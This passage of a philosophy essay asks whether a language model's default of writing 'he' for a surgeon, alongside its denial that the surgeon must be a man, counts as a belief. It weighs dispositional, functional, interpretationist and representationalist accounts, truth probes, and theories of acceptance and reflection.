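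Phenomenal dispositions are especially hard to attribute to models, because nobody has established that a model feels anything when its predictions fail. Schwitzgebel includes them because they are part of what we want to know when we ask what people believe. If we wonder whether a friend finds plaid dungarees hideous, we want to know what she will say and buy, but also what she will privately think of a boyfriend who wears them. On his account, a being with no experiences at all would therefore be a borderline believer at best. *AI Wellbeing* favours theories without this requirement, arguing that if aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while still being unsure whether they could have conscious experiences.

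Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, proposes a way to talk about models without settling that dispute. He introduces "belief*", pronounced with the asterisk if one remembers, for a state with the behavioural and cognitive dispositions of belief and no commitment to consciousness. A language model has a belief* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

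1. When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently outputs P or text with similar content.
2. When P is relevant to something else it is writing, it frequently outputs P or similar text. An example is a question about Q, where P would support an inference to Q.
3. It rarely outputs the negation of P, or text that a reader would naturally take as an admission of ignorance about P. It also rarely negates anything that follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs*.
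4. When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply Q, and Q matters to the text ahead, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against P.

The second and fourth conditions are about inference, so a tendency to rely on P when working out something else is part of having the belief*, as well as evidence for it. This is the strongest support any dispositional account gives to the idea that a default could be a belief.

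Let P be the proposition that this surgeon is a man. The second condition looks fairly well satisfied, since the model writes text that fits P in 80 of 100 samples. The third looks doubtful, because a reader would naturally take "No, that doesn't follow" as an admission that the model can't tell. The fourth would need tests like the envelope test. The first is untested, since "Does it follow that the surgeon is a man?" is a different question from "Is the surgeon a man?" But a model that answers no to the former would probably answer the latter by pointing out that the sentence doesn't give the surgeon's gender. If so, it lacks the belief*, or has it only in a very patchy form.

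Let P be the proposition that most surgeons are men, and suppose that the model agrees with P whenever asked. The model then meets the first and third conditions. The pronoun counts toward the second and fourth, and the denials, as we saw earlier, are compatible with this weaker belief. So the facts that count against a belief* about this surgeon fit a belief* about surgeons in general quite well. We should check whether a weaker proposition fits both a model's default and its considered answer before deciding that the two conflict.

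Schwitzgebel did not think that the models he tried in March 2025 generally met his conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then counted along the row and ended with cobalt. He made an exception for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, on which the models were very stable and drew the right connections. Those models are now old, and only new tests can show whether his verdict holds for current ones.

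He sets no exact threshold for belief*. The description only has to be good enough for its purpose. A publisher who wants to know how a model will portray surgeons in children's books loses little by saying that it "thinks" surgeons are men. Someone who wants to know whether the model lied when it said no needs a much closer match, because the accusation depends on the model believing what it denied.

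### Functional role

Dispositions concern what a state leads to, but functionalists usually also include what causes it. Their standard example is pain, which typically results from things like pinching, heat and injury, and typically causes groaning, disrupted thought and avoidance. On their view, a state with that causal role is pain. Likewise, the belief that it is raining would be a state that typically results from seeing rain or hearing about it, leads people who want to stay dry to take umbrellas, and combines with the belief that the roof leaks to produce the belief that the floor is wet.

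Schwitzgebel explains in his 2002 paper that many functionalists include causes because they want to define mental states without mental vocabulary. Geronimo's case shows that this won't work for one belief at a time, because what he does depends on his other beliefs and desires. So they hope to define the whole network of states together through its physical causes, its effects and its internal connections. Schwitzgebel doesn't share that aim, so he sees no need to mention causes in his account of belief.

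In the surgeon case, the output side of the role includes writing "he" and "Mr". The internal side is combining the conclusion that the surgeon is a man with other information. Suppose the text has said that the men's changing room is on the second floor. If the model then sends the surgeon to the second floor to change, it has used the surgeon's sex to work out something that the word "surgeon" doesn't suggest by association.

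The input side is harder to satisfy. People usually come to believe that a particular surgeon is a man by meeting him, hearing about him or reasoning from what they know about surgeons. Only the last could apply when a model fills the gap in the sentence. If a model writes "he" more often for surgeons than for people in general, and less often when told that the hospital's surgeons are women, its state has roughly the right kind of cause. OLMo-2-1B's preference for "he" lacks that kind of cause because it isn't specific to surgeons.

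Some philosophers hold that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss Grace Helton's argument for this requirement. She holds that people have a belief only if they ought to revise it given strong evidence against it, and that they ought to do something only if they can. The requirement seems to exclude anything stored in a model's weights, which stay fixed while people use the model.

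Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adjust to information within a conversation. A model that reads "the surgeon, Dr Anna Weiss" will probably switch to "she". They suggest that, on this view, a model could have occurrent beliefs without standing ones. That would be a problem for the surgeon case, which mainly concerns a standing belief. After the conversation about Dr Weiss, the weights are the same as before, and the next conversation starts with the same 80 per cent tendency. A defender of standing beliefs could answer that the weights changed in response to text during training and could change again with further training, so the tendency is open to revision, but only when the developer chooses to train the model.

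### Interpreting the model

Interpretationists, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as a whole. As Goldstein and Levinstein put the view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views about the world that have to be true for those actions to succeed. Some versions of this view might imply that even thermometers have beliefs. According to *AI Wellbeing*, interpretationists like Dennett respond that being interpretable in this way is enough for belief only if the interpretation explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

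Goldstein and Levinstein consider two obstacles to interpreting language models in this way. The first is that a bare model can only produce text, which may seem too little to count as action. They reply that much of human life now takes place in text, and that a person confined to writing could clearly have beliefs. Some models also control robots. Google's PaLM-E could direct a robotic limb to pick out a bag of crisps from other objects. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, can accept or leave both with nothing. After playing the responder, the older of two ChatGPT models made more generous proposals.

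Coding agents, which are models connected to tools for writing and running programs, offer better evidence. They break a goal into steps, test their code and revise the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believed the bug was in one file and then found it in another. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: users set the agents' goals, each session typically starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agents' apparent goals may be a patchwork of tendencies from training and instructions.

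The second obstacle, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as potentially the most serious, is instability. A small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its outputs as steps toward one goal. The surgeon model's "he" and "no" are an example. The two replies Goldstein and Levinstein sketch lead to quite different verdicts on this case.

One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. The agent that writes the story takes the surgeon to be a man and the agent that answers the question doesn't, which is no more inconsistent than two people disagreeing. But on this view, the 100 samples come from 100 agents, 20 of which don't take the surgeon to be a man. The 80 per cent tendency belongs to the weights they all share, so it isn't a belief of any one agent.

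The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its statements sometimes differ from its beliefs. The model would then believe that the surgeon is a man but say otherwise because users prefer that answer. This is possible, but the desire to please could equally explain the "he", since users like stories that read smoothly, and then the behaviour gives no reason to attribute a belief about the surgeon. An interpreter needs a case in which attributing the belief predicts an output that the desire to please alone doesn't. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that interpretationists look for.

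### The representationalist objection

All these accounts let us attribute beliefs without looking inside the believer. Representationalists think the accounts leave out what a belief is, because they hold that believing something means having an inner representation of it that is used in the right way. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) defends a version in which the representations are structured like sentences.

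Their first argument is that a disposition to behave can't cause behaviour without some mental event, such as the activation of a representation, just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something strikes it. A dispositionalist might reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this must be something psychological, since beliefs correspond to no tidy kinds of brain state, and that the obvious candidate is a representation. Inference makes the problem worse, because when someone infers Q from P, believing P helps cause them to believe Q. A theory that includes dispositions to infer therefore already treats beliefs as causes.

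They also use an old experiment with playing cards. People who had to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference by saying that the second representation contains negations, which take people longer to process. A dispositionalist can list the slowness among the dispositions that go with believing that a card is neither a diamond nor a heart, but this only describes the result and doesn't explain it.

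They also argue that beliefs can be true or false, and that it's unclear how a disposition could be either, whereas a representation can be correct or incorrect about the world. They add that a person who doesn't know that two names refer to the same thing can believe something about it under one name but not the other. Having two representations of the same thing would explain this.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also try to explain conflicting behaviour. Someone who sincerely says that the races are equal may still cross the street to avoid a person of another race. They propose that this person has an egalitarian belief and a racist one in separate stores, or "fragments", and that speech draws on one while low-level behaviour draws on the other. If the surgeon model works the same way, one stored representation guides its stories and another guides its answers to questions. It could then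 have both beliefs, and its denial would not be evidence against the belief that guides its stories. But this explanation needs independent evidence of two stores, because the outputs that led us to suggest them can't also prove that they exist.

In his paper on superficialism, Schwitzgebel answers that research on inner structure tells us how belief works in humans, or perhaps in mammals, but an account of belief meant to cover aliens and machines as well shouldn't depend on such details. Finding the brain mechanism behind extraversion would be interesting, but a person with a different mechanism and all the same tendencies would be just as extraverted. He also imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who have different inner workings but would say, do, feel and infer all the same things about plaid dungarees. If we said that Trina "believes" they are hideous and Jordan only "schmelieves"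 it, we would soon want a word for what the two have in common, and that word would be more useful than the other two.

He also points out that "because" doesn't always introduce a cause in the form of an inner mechanism. We can say that a glass broke because it was fragile. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that such explanations help us understand and predict things, just as someone's conscientiousness helps explain why they have no credit card debt. But they deny that these explanations show how the behaviour comes about.

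The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. The card experiment shows that inner structure helps explain why people have their dispositions. It doesn't show that having the belief consists in having that structure, any more than an explanation of why glass breaks easily shows that only glass can be fragile. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would answer that we should accept whatever our best explanations of belief include, and those include representations. They prefer to define belief by the laws psychologists discover instead of by common sense, a position called psychofunctionalism.

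One of their examples is a 1959 experiment. People did a very dull task, and the experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell others it was fun. Those paid $1 later said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. The standard explanation is that $1 was too little to justify a lie, so they escaped the discomfort by coming to believe they had told the truth. If beliefs must obey laws like this one, a model's states would have to behave like human beliefs in some surprising ways, which a common-sense standard would not require.

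### Looking for beliefs inside a model

For language models, representationalism has a practical advantage because researchers can inspect and alter every number inside an open model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers should use this access, since the usual ways of measuring belief from behaviour don't work well on models.

One of these methods pays people according to how accurate their forecasts are. Suppose someone reports a probability x for a proposition, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their real credence is p, they can expect to receive

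p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²).

The derivative of the average payment with respect to x is 2(p − x), so the average payment is highest when x equals p. Someone with a credence of 0.8 can expect 84 cents for reporting 0.8, 80 cents for reporting 1 and 75 cents for reporting 0.5. The payment gives someone a reason to report their credence honestly only if they receive the money and want it. A model doesn't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would want it.

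Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, some way in which the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark in generating text. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small separate program that receives only the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a sentence. They train the probe on sentences they have labelled true or false, then test whether it can label new ones. A successful probe may be detecting the model's representation of truth, or only something that correlates with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for telling whether a representation is like a belief.

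**Accuracy.** The representation should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know. Otherwise, true beliefs could not help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy alone is not enough. One probe was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had therefore not found anything that tracked truth in general.

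If a model's representations of truth are coherent, a model that represents a sentence as true should represent its negation as false, and rewording the sentence should make no difference. For example, it should give "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same truth value. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model should not represent both answers as true. Coherence alone doesn't show that a model is representing truth, because other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, are also roughly coherent.

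**Uniformity** requires that the same method of reading the representation work for cities, numbers, people and other subjects. This lets researchers use a probe on questions whose answers they don't already know. Herrmann and Levinstein mention a study that gives some evidence against uniformity. In that study, the direction that separated true from false statements differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

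**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by changing the activations for a true sentence to resemble those for a false one. If the model then does worse at classifying the sentence as true or false, it was probably using the representation they changed.

For the surgeon case, a researcher could give the model the story up to the gap, add "The surgeon is a man", and read the probe. The story leaves the answer open, so the researcher couldn't test the probe's accuracy on that sentence. They would have to establish accuracy on settled facts and rely on uniformity to apply the probe to an unfinished story. Coherence would require "The surgeon is a woman" to get the opposite reading. To test use, the researcher would reverse the reading and see whether "he" and "Mr" became rarer. If all this worked, and the probe still read "true"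 while the model answered no, a representationalist would have good evidence that the default was a belief. If the probe read "uncertain" in both settings, the pronoun would look more like a guess.

None of the sources discussed here ran that experiment on the surgeon sentence, but Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested the four criteria in general in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained simple probes on two kinds of activation, the residual stream and the outputs of single attention heads. The residual stream is the list of numbers for each token that every layer of the network adds to, and attention heads are the components that move information from one token to another.

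In large models, the probes separated true from false sentences well, and pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subject areas. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism.

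The result on coherence matters most for the surgeon model, whose outputs vary with how a question is phrased. If the model's internal representations of truth are only moderately coherent, it may have no settled internal answer about the surgeon for a probe to find. The results on use and uniformity also have a weaker reading. Changing activations along a direction shows that the direction can influence the output, but the model may not rely on it much without this intervention. And a probe trained on many subjects may work across them partly because its training selected a direction that suits them all. Still, the findings make it harder to argue that models have no belief-like states, and so harder to dismiss the surgeon default on that ground alone.

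### Why probes need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can identify beliefs even when they meet such criteria. One worry is that researchers find the concepts they look for. Some of the best-known probes read the board state from a model trained on Othello moves, and their results depended heavily on whether researchers labelled the squares as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth could instead have detected "what experts widely believe", which would match truth on most test sentences.

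Friedman and Duede's main worry is that probes can't distinguish belief from other states that play a similar role. The philosopher Michael Bratman described one such state, acceptance, as treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. For example, a builder may accept the highest estimate of his costs when planning a budget, though he expects to spend less. An accepted claim guides behaviour, can come up in many subjects and has to fit reasonably well with other claims, so it could meet much the same criteria as a belief. The difference shows only across situations, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while what a person accepts can vary with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede add that if a model's beliefs are fragmented, each context may bring out a different one, and a probe trained in one context could miss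 the others.

Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with behaviour in many realistic settings and to use probes alongside it. They draw a parallel with neuroscientists who argue that nobody can understand the brain by studying it apart from behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein put less emphasis on behaviour, because they doubt that it alone will reveal stable beliefs in a model. The two positions still overlap, since Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use already requires a link to behaviour, and Friedman and Duede would keep using probes. They disagree mainly about where the evidence is weakest.

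Acceptance is a plausible alternative to belief in the surgeon case. The story needs a pronoun, and a model could treat the surgeon as a man for the purposes of the story without believing it. Following Friedman and Duede, we could vary the evidence and the stakes separately. We could change the evidence by stating in the prompt that most surgeons at this hospital are women, and raise the stakes by asking for the same sentence in a legal statement where a wrong pronoun would cause trouble. Belief is the better description if "he" becomes rarer when we change the evidence but not when we raise the stakes, and acceptance is better if "he" becomes rarer only when we raise the stakes.

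A drop in both conditions would be harder to interpret, because high stakes can override a belief without removing it, as in Ross and Schroeder's sandwich example. A model that wrote "they" in the legal statement could have kept its belief but stopped relying on it. To find out whether it had kept the belief, we would have to check the rest of the statement, for example to see whether it still called the surgeon's spouse his wife.

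## Reflective assent and sub-personal defaults

Suppose the model writes "they" in the legal statement but still refers to the surgeon's spouse as "his wife". Some state inside the model is then still leading it to treat the surgeon as a man. Many philosophers would still ask whether this state is the model's own view or only a process inside it, because much of what guides people's behaviour isn't their view of anything. There is a different reason to count the model's "no" as its view, since the answer seems to result from considering a question. We can use "reflective assent" to mean accepting a proposition as a result of considering whether it is true.

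### States of a person and states of a part

Daniel Dennett drew one version of this distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). When a woman touches a hot stove and pulls her hand away, we can explain what she did by saying that it hurt. This explanation is about her, and Dennett placed it on the personal level. An explanation of how the pain moved her hand is on the sub-personal level. It describes nerves and muscles, which do not feel pain. A sub-personal state helps explain what the woman does, but we attribute it to a part of her or a process in her.

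Language models have parts too. A single attention head might help produce "he" by carrying information from "surgeon" to the blank where the pronoun goes, but nobody would say that the head thinks the surgeon is a man. It is harder to say whether the default as a whole belongs to the model or only to such parts, and Dennett's distinction doesn't include a test for deciding this.

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls a state subdoxastic if it helps cause a person's beliefs without being a belief itself. For example, English speakers can usually tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, though most can't say how they know. They presumably rely on stored information about grammar, but Stich finds it intuitively clear that this information isn't among their beliefs.

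He traces the intuition to two differences. The first is conscious access. Normal adults can usually report a belief when asked and become aware of it when they attend to it, but they can't do either with the rules of their grammar. The second is that these stored rules play almost no part in the rest of a person's reasoning, which Stich calls inferential isolation. For example, a student might believe that if English has a certain rule, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Even if her brain uses that rule to process English, this won't lead her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though believing that English has the rule probably would. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that, given suitable further beliefs, almost any of them can help lead to almost any other.

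Stich used this account against Gilbert Harman. Harman had argued that perceiving distance involves inference and that inference relates only beliefs, so even the stimulation of the retina must count as a belief. Stich agreed that perception probably involves inference, but concluded that inference can also involve states other than beliefs. If Stich is right, the surgeon default could pass every test for inference and still be subdoxastic, so we would also have to find out how widely the model can use the conclusion.

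Stich also discusses an experiment in which the psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why. Some state in them had presumably registered the size of the pupils, and asking about the pupils might have led some of them to notice the difference. Stich thinks the question would have prompted them to form a new belief. By contrast, asking someone for her mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief she already has. The surgeon model may likewise work out its "no" only when someone asks. If so, the "no" is weak evidence about the state that produced "he".

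Stich also allows for beliefs that a person can't report because some mechanism actively blocks the report, as psychoanalysts suppose. If training a model to give harmless answers has a similar effect, the model's denial of a default doesn't show that the default is subdoxastic.

### Opinion, acceptance and reflective belief

Other philosophers distinguish two states that both belong to the person. Dennett himself separated beliefs from opinions in *How to Change Your Mind* (1978). Beliefs can be tacit, according to the University of Hong Kong lecture notes *Dennett’s Response to Eliminativism*. An opinion requires language because it commits a person to the truth of a sentence, much like a bet on it. A juror who weighs the evidence and concludes that the defendant is guilty has formed an opinion. Dennett thought that beliefs predict behaviour directly, and that opinions predict it only as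 far as they match the person's beliefs.

L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), treated belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it. People can't choose their beliefs in this sense. He described acceptance, which is close to Bratman's notion, as a policy of using a proposition as a premise, which people can choose to adopt, as Bratman's builder does when he budgets for the highest estimate.

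Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, argues that humans hold two kinds of beliefs. They store intuitive beliefs in what he calls a data-base and use them as premises without having to think about where they came from. A reflective belief is embedded in another belief that gives a reason to accept it. For example, a Christian may believe that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one because the Church teaches that this is a holy mystery. She affirms the doctrine sincerely, but she doesn't reason from it as freely as she does from the belief that it is raining.

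Sperber grants that people who trust a source often drop the words "the Church teaches that" and store the rest as an ordinary belief. A traveller who hears from a railway employee that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45 may soon forget the employee and remember the time. But he argues that this doesn't always happen, because people can hold a sentence in mind, as if in quotation marks, when they only half understand it and lack the concepts to restate it in their own terms. They then have nothing to transfer to the data-base except the quoted words.

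Keith Frankish also defends two kinds of belief, in a reply to Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. He discusses Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, an academic who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that the races are equal in intelligence. Yet she consistently gives black students lower grades and feels surprised when one does well. Frankish thinks both states are beliefs but guide her in different ways. Her reflective belief has an effect when she consciously recalls it, for instance when she campaigns for fairer grading. Her non-reflective belief works by default and needs no conscious thought. It can also affect what she says, as when she remarks that a particular student isn't very bright.

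Cohen calls the involuntary state belief and the deliberate one acceptance, while Sperber and Frankish call both belief. The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology, but Frankish points out a practical difference: argument is more likely to change a reflective belief than a non-reflective one. Something similar may be true of models. A developer who wants a model to write fewer stories in which surgeons are men by default may get little help from its readiness to agree that women can be surgeons.

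### What a model could show

Researchers can test inferential isolation in a model without settling what the model is conscious of. The changing-room example tests whether the model uses the surgeon's sex at all. A test in Stich's spirit would use a connection so arbitrary that the model couldn't have learned it from other texts. Suppose the model reads a story that states that the hospital puts male surgeons' letters in Box 4 and female surgeons' in Box 9. The model then has to name the box that a letter to the surgeon went into. Researchers would swap the numbers in half the runs, in case the model is biased toward one of them.

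If the model chooses the men's box about 80 times in 100, it can use its default to reach a conclusion otherwise unrelated to surgery. If it chooses each box about equally often but still writes "he" 80 times, the default looks more like a stored rule of grammar. Researchers would have to count the pronouns in stories that contain the same rule about boxes, because the rule's mention of male and female surgeons could itself prompt the model to reconsider.

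No test should require perfect integration, since ordinary beliefs don't have it. Marley-Payne points out that many people can't say whether any four-letter English word ends in "-eny", although they would spell "deny" correctly if asked. A default could therefore fail to reach some conclusions and still be as well integrated as many beliefs. Failure across many unrelated tasks would be much stronger evidence of poor integration.

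Conscious access is harder to apply to a language model. On Stich's account, believers can report what they believe, and they typically have a characteristic experience when they attend to it. We can count a model's reports, but even if they describe its internal states accurately, we would need a further assumption to connect them with experience. Cohen's definition of belief raises the same problem, since it mentions a feeling that something is true. His notion of acceptance is easier to apply, because researchers can observe whether a model keeps using a proposition as a premise.

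*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that ordinary practice gives us a defeasible basis for attributing mental states to language models if we can understand those states in metaphysically undemanding terms. It counts knowledge, belief and desire among such states, and recommends more caution about conscious experience. So someone who requires conscious access for belief is treating belief as metaphysically demanding, and needs an argument for doing so.

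A state can also have one of the two marks without the other. A blog post that shares Stich's title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who can consciously judge that a principle of grammar is true but doesn't draw inferences from it, even when she has the other beliefs she would need. Similarly, a model might agree whenever asked that most surgeons are men but never use this to solve a problem, in which case its agreement would be a poor guide to what it relies on.

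### The argument from reflection

Marley-Payne uses the name "intellectualism" for the view that when people's words and considered judgements conflict with the rest of their behaviour, they believe what they say. One way to defend a similar view starts from the idea that beliefs are states a person answers for. Applied to defaults, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a state is someone's belief, she is answerable for it. It makes sense to ask for her reasons and to expect her to give the belief up if she finds none.
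2. She is answerable for a state in this way only if she would endorse its content on considering whether it is true.
3. She rejects the content of the default when she considers it.
4. The default is therefore not her belief, though it may be a sub-personal state that explains some of what she does.

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) gives the first premise much of its appeal. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally answer by thinking about the weather, not about yourself. Moran calls the resulting statement an avowal. It commits you to the truth of what you say, so other people can fairly ask for your reasons. You can also report a belief of yours without committing yourself to its truth. A woman in therapy may accept her analyst's evidence that she believes her brother betrayed her, but she can't avow that belief if she finds no reason to think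 he did.

The surgeon model's "no" has the form of an avowal, because it answers a question about what the sentence supports. It is less clear whether the model is answerable for it. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* takes a standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats giving a reason as a move in a social practice. In that practice, speakers take on commitments, can lose their entitlement to a claim that turns out to clash with another, and have to stand by any repairs they make.

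We could look for some of this within a conversation. After the model has denied that the surgeon must be a man, a user could point out that its story calls the surgeon "he". If the model corrected the pronoun or explained it as a choice made for the story, and then stuck to that answer, it would be doing part of what Brandom's practice requires. But the correction ordinarily wouldn't carry over to the next conversation, so the 99 consistent denials don't show that the model remembers and keeps a commitment.

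### Beliefs without reflection

Animals and infants pose a problem for the first premise. A dog that sees its owner drop a ball behind the sofa will look for it there, and we naturally say the dog believes the ball is behind the sofa, even though it can't give reasons. This counterexample isn't decisive, because attributing beliefs to animals and infants is controversial, as Dennett observes in *True Believers* (1981). Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, trace the controversy mainly to disagreement about what belief is. Some philosophers hold that animals have no beliefs because they have no language.

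Other accounts explain why the dog qualifies as a believer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Dretske holds that an organism has beliefs if it has an integrated set of internal systems whose function is to track features of the world, acquired partly through associative learning and ready to guide its behaviour. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards deeper water with less oxygen, but they don't have full beliefs because they have only one such system and didn't acquire it through learning. A dog could meet all of Dretske's conditions without ever reflecting.

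A defender of the argument could limit it to creatures that can reflect. But it would be odd if gaining this ability turned existing beliefs into something else. A toddler who thinks her shoes are under the bed doesn't stop believing it on the day she learns to give reasons. The defender could reply that a belief survives as long as she wouldn't reject it, but then the argument depends entirely on the second premise.

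Moran's own example counts against that premise. The woman in therapy doesn't endorse the thought that her brother betrayed her, yet she is right to attribute the belief to herself. A belief she can't avow is defective, but it is still a belief. So Moran's account of avowal can explain why a person feels estranged from a default she rejects, but it doesn't show that the default isn't a belief.

Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that reflection has no special standing. People often recommend it as a check on beliefs they formed without thinking, but he considers it one more psychological process, which can be unreliable too. If every unreliable process needs a check, then so does reflection, and so does the check on reflection. He draws on evidence that people are often wrong about why they think what they do. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers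 compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and would presumably have said the same after more thought.

Marley-Payne describes experiments in which thinking about reasons made people's judgements worse. Basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting a game's result did less well overall than experts who simply predicted it. People who gave reasons before predicting how long their relationship would last were also less accurate. In other fields, such as advanced science, careful thought plainly helps. Reflective prompting may likewise help language models with some questions and mislead them on others.

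The defender can answer that the second premise is about which states belong to a person, and that people are responsible for bad judgements as well as good ones. This is a fair reply to Kornblith, but it gives up the most natural reason for favouring reflection, that reflection brings people closer to the truth. The defender then needs another explanation of why endorsement makes a state someone's own.

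### Which state responds to evidence

Intellectualists also argue that only the states behind considered judgement are sophisticated enough to be beliefs. Tamar Gendler discusses visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who sincerely say that it will hold them but still tremble. They would change their judgement at once if they got evidence that the glass was weak, but they keep trembling whatever the staff tell them. Gendler concludes that they believe they are safe, and calls the state behind the trembling an "alief".

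Marley-Payne replies that considered judgements often respond to evidence slowly or selectively. A student may read a sound proof that some infinities are larger than others and need several more readings before he believes it. A teenager may revise his opinion about the job market when his friends correct him, but not when his parents tell him the same thing.

But unreflective states can be quite flexible. For example, Ben knows that roadworks have closed his usual bridge, and says so, but sets off for work on the old route anyway. He takes his dry cleaning because that route passes the cleaner's, and he turns back when he sees the diversion signs. The unreflective state guiding him combines with other information and responds to what he sees. Marley-Payne therefore rejects the claim that only considered judgements are sophisticated enough to be beliefs, and prefers an account that counts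 any sufficiently sophisticated state as a belief if it has the right role in guiding action.

The surgeon model could even reverse the intellectualist's picture, if its considered answer turns out to be the reflex. Suppose a user adds that every surgeon at this hospital is a man, and asks again whether it follows that this surgeon is a man. The correct answer is now yes. A model that still answers no is responding to the topic of the question instead of the evidence. If the same model switches from "he" to "she" when the story names Dr Anna Weiss, its default responds to evidence better than its considered answer does.

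In his reply to Marley-Payne, Frankish accepts most of this but points out that if both of Juliet's states are beliefs, they flatly contradict each other, and we need to explain why she doesn't notice and correct this. He suggests that reflective and non-reflective beliefs belong to two fairly separate systems of inference. Marley-Payne thinks two systems are too few, since snap judgements, mental images, sincere statements and unconscious actions can all conflict. He proposes that people believe things relative to tasks. The surgeon model could then believe that the surgeon is a man relative to writing stories, but not relative to answering questions about them. Like the fragments that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose, these task-relative beliefs need support beyond the behaviour that suggested them.

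### The argument from norms of belief

A different argument, from the philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman, would rule out both the default and the considered answer as beliefs. Many philosophers hold that beliefs are subject to a norm, usually that they should be true. Hernandez Flowerman distinguishes three views. Some philosophers deny that belief has any norms, "mere constitutivists" accept a norm but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, and normativists accept one in a stronger sense. She argues that if either the constitutivists or the normativists are right, language models can't have beliefs or intentions, given their structure.

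In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) set out an argument of this kind step by step, though they later limit it. They begin by comparing belief with imagination. If someone imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant, her imagining isn't defective just because she isn't one. If she believes it, her belief is defective, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. Being held to a standard of truth is therefore part of what makes a state a belief.

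The standard is different for a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Its internal states do their job if they help it predict text. The model may build an accurate picture of the world because accuracy helps. But if a simpler, false picture worked better, it would not be defective by that standard. So none of the model's states has truth as its standard, and none is a belief. This argument applies even if the states represent the world, so answering Hattiangadi and Schoubye's doubts about meaning would not refute it.

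Hofweber and colleagues think further training can change the standard for a model's internal states. When human raters reward truthful answers during that training, those states also acquire the function of being truthful. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it from the start on text its developers chose for being true, might have a similar effect. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe is true, which isn't always true.

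On this account, the surgeon model's "no" may be a better candidate for a belief than its "he", if the "no" comes from training for truthfulness and the "he" from predicting text. But the training that Zhao and colleagues studied rewarded harmless answers. Truth is not the standard for a state selected to produce harmless answers or to predict text. The training behind a particular answer therefore matters, and for most commercial models nobody outside the company knows it in enough detail.

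It is also doubtful that a state's origin settles whether truth is its standard. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and it favoured true beliefs only as a means to that. If truth's usefulness as a means doesn't make it the standard for a model's states, a defender of the argument has to explain why it does for ours. The defender could answer that people criticise each other's false beliefs and correct their own, and that this practice sets a standard that evolution didn't. But people also criticise and correct the answers of language models. If the standard has to come from the believer, the argument again depends on answerability and no longer on how training works.

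### Reading belief from a "yes"

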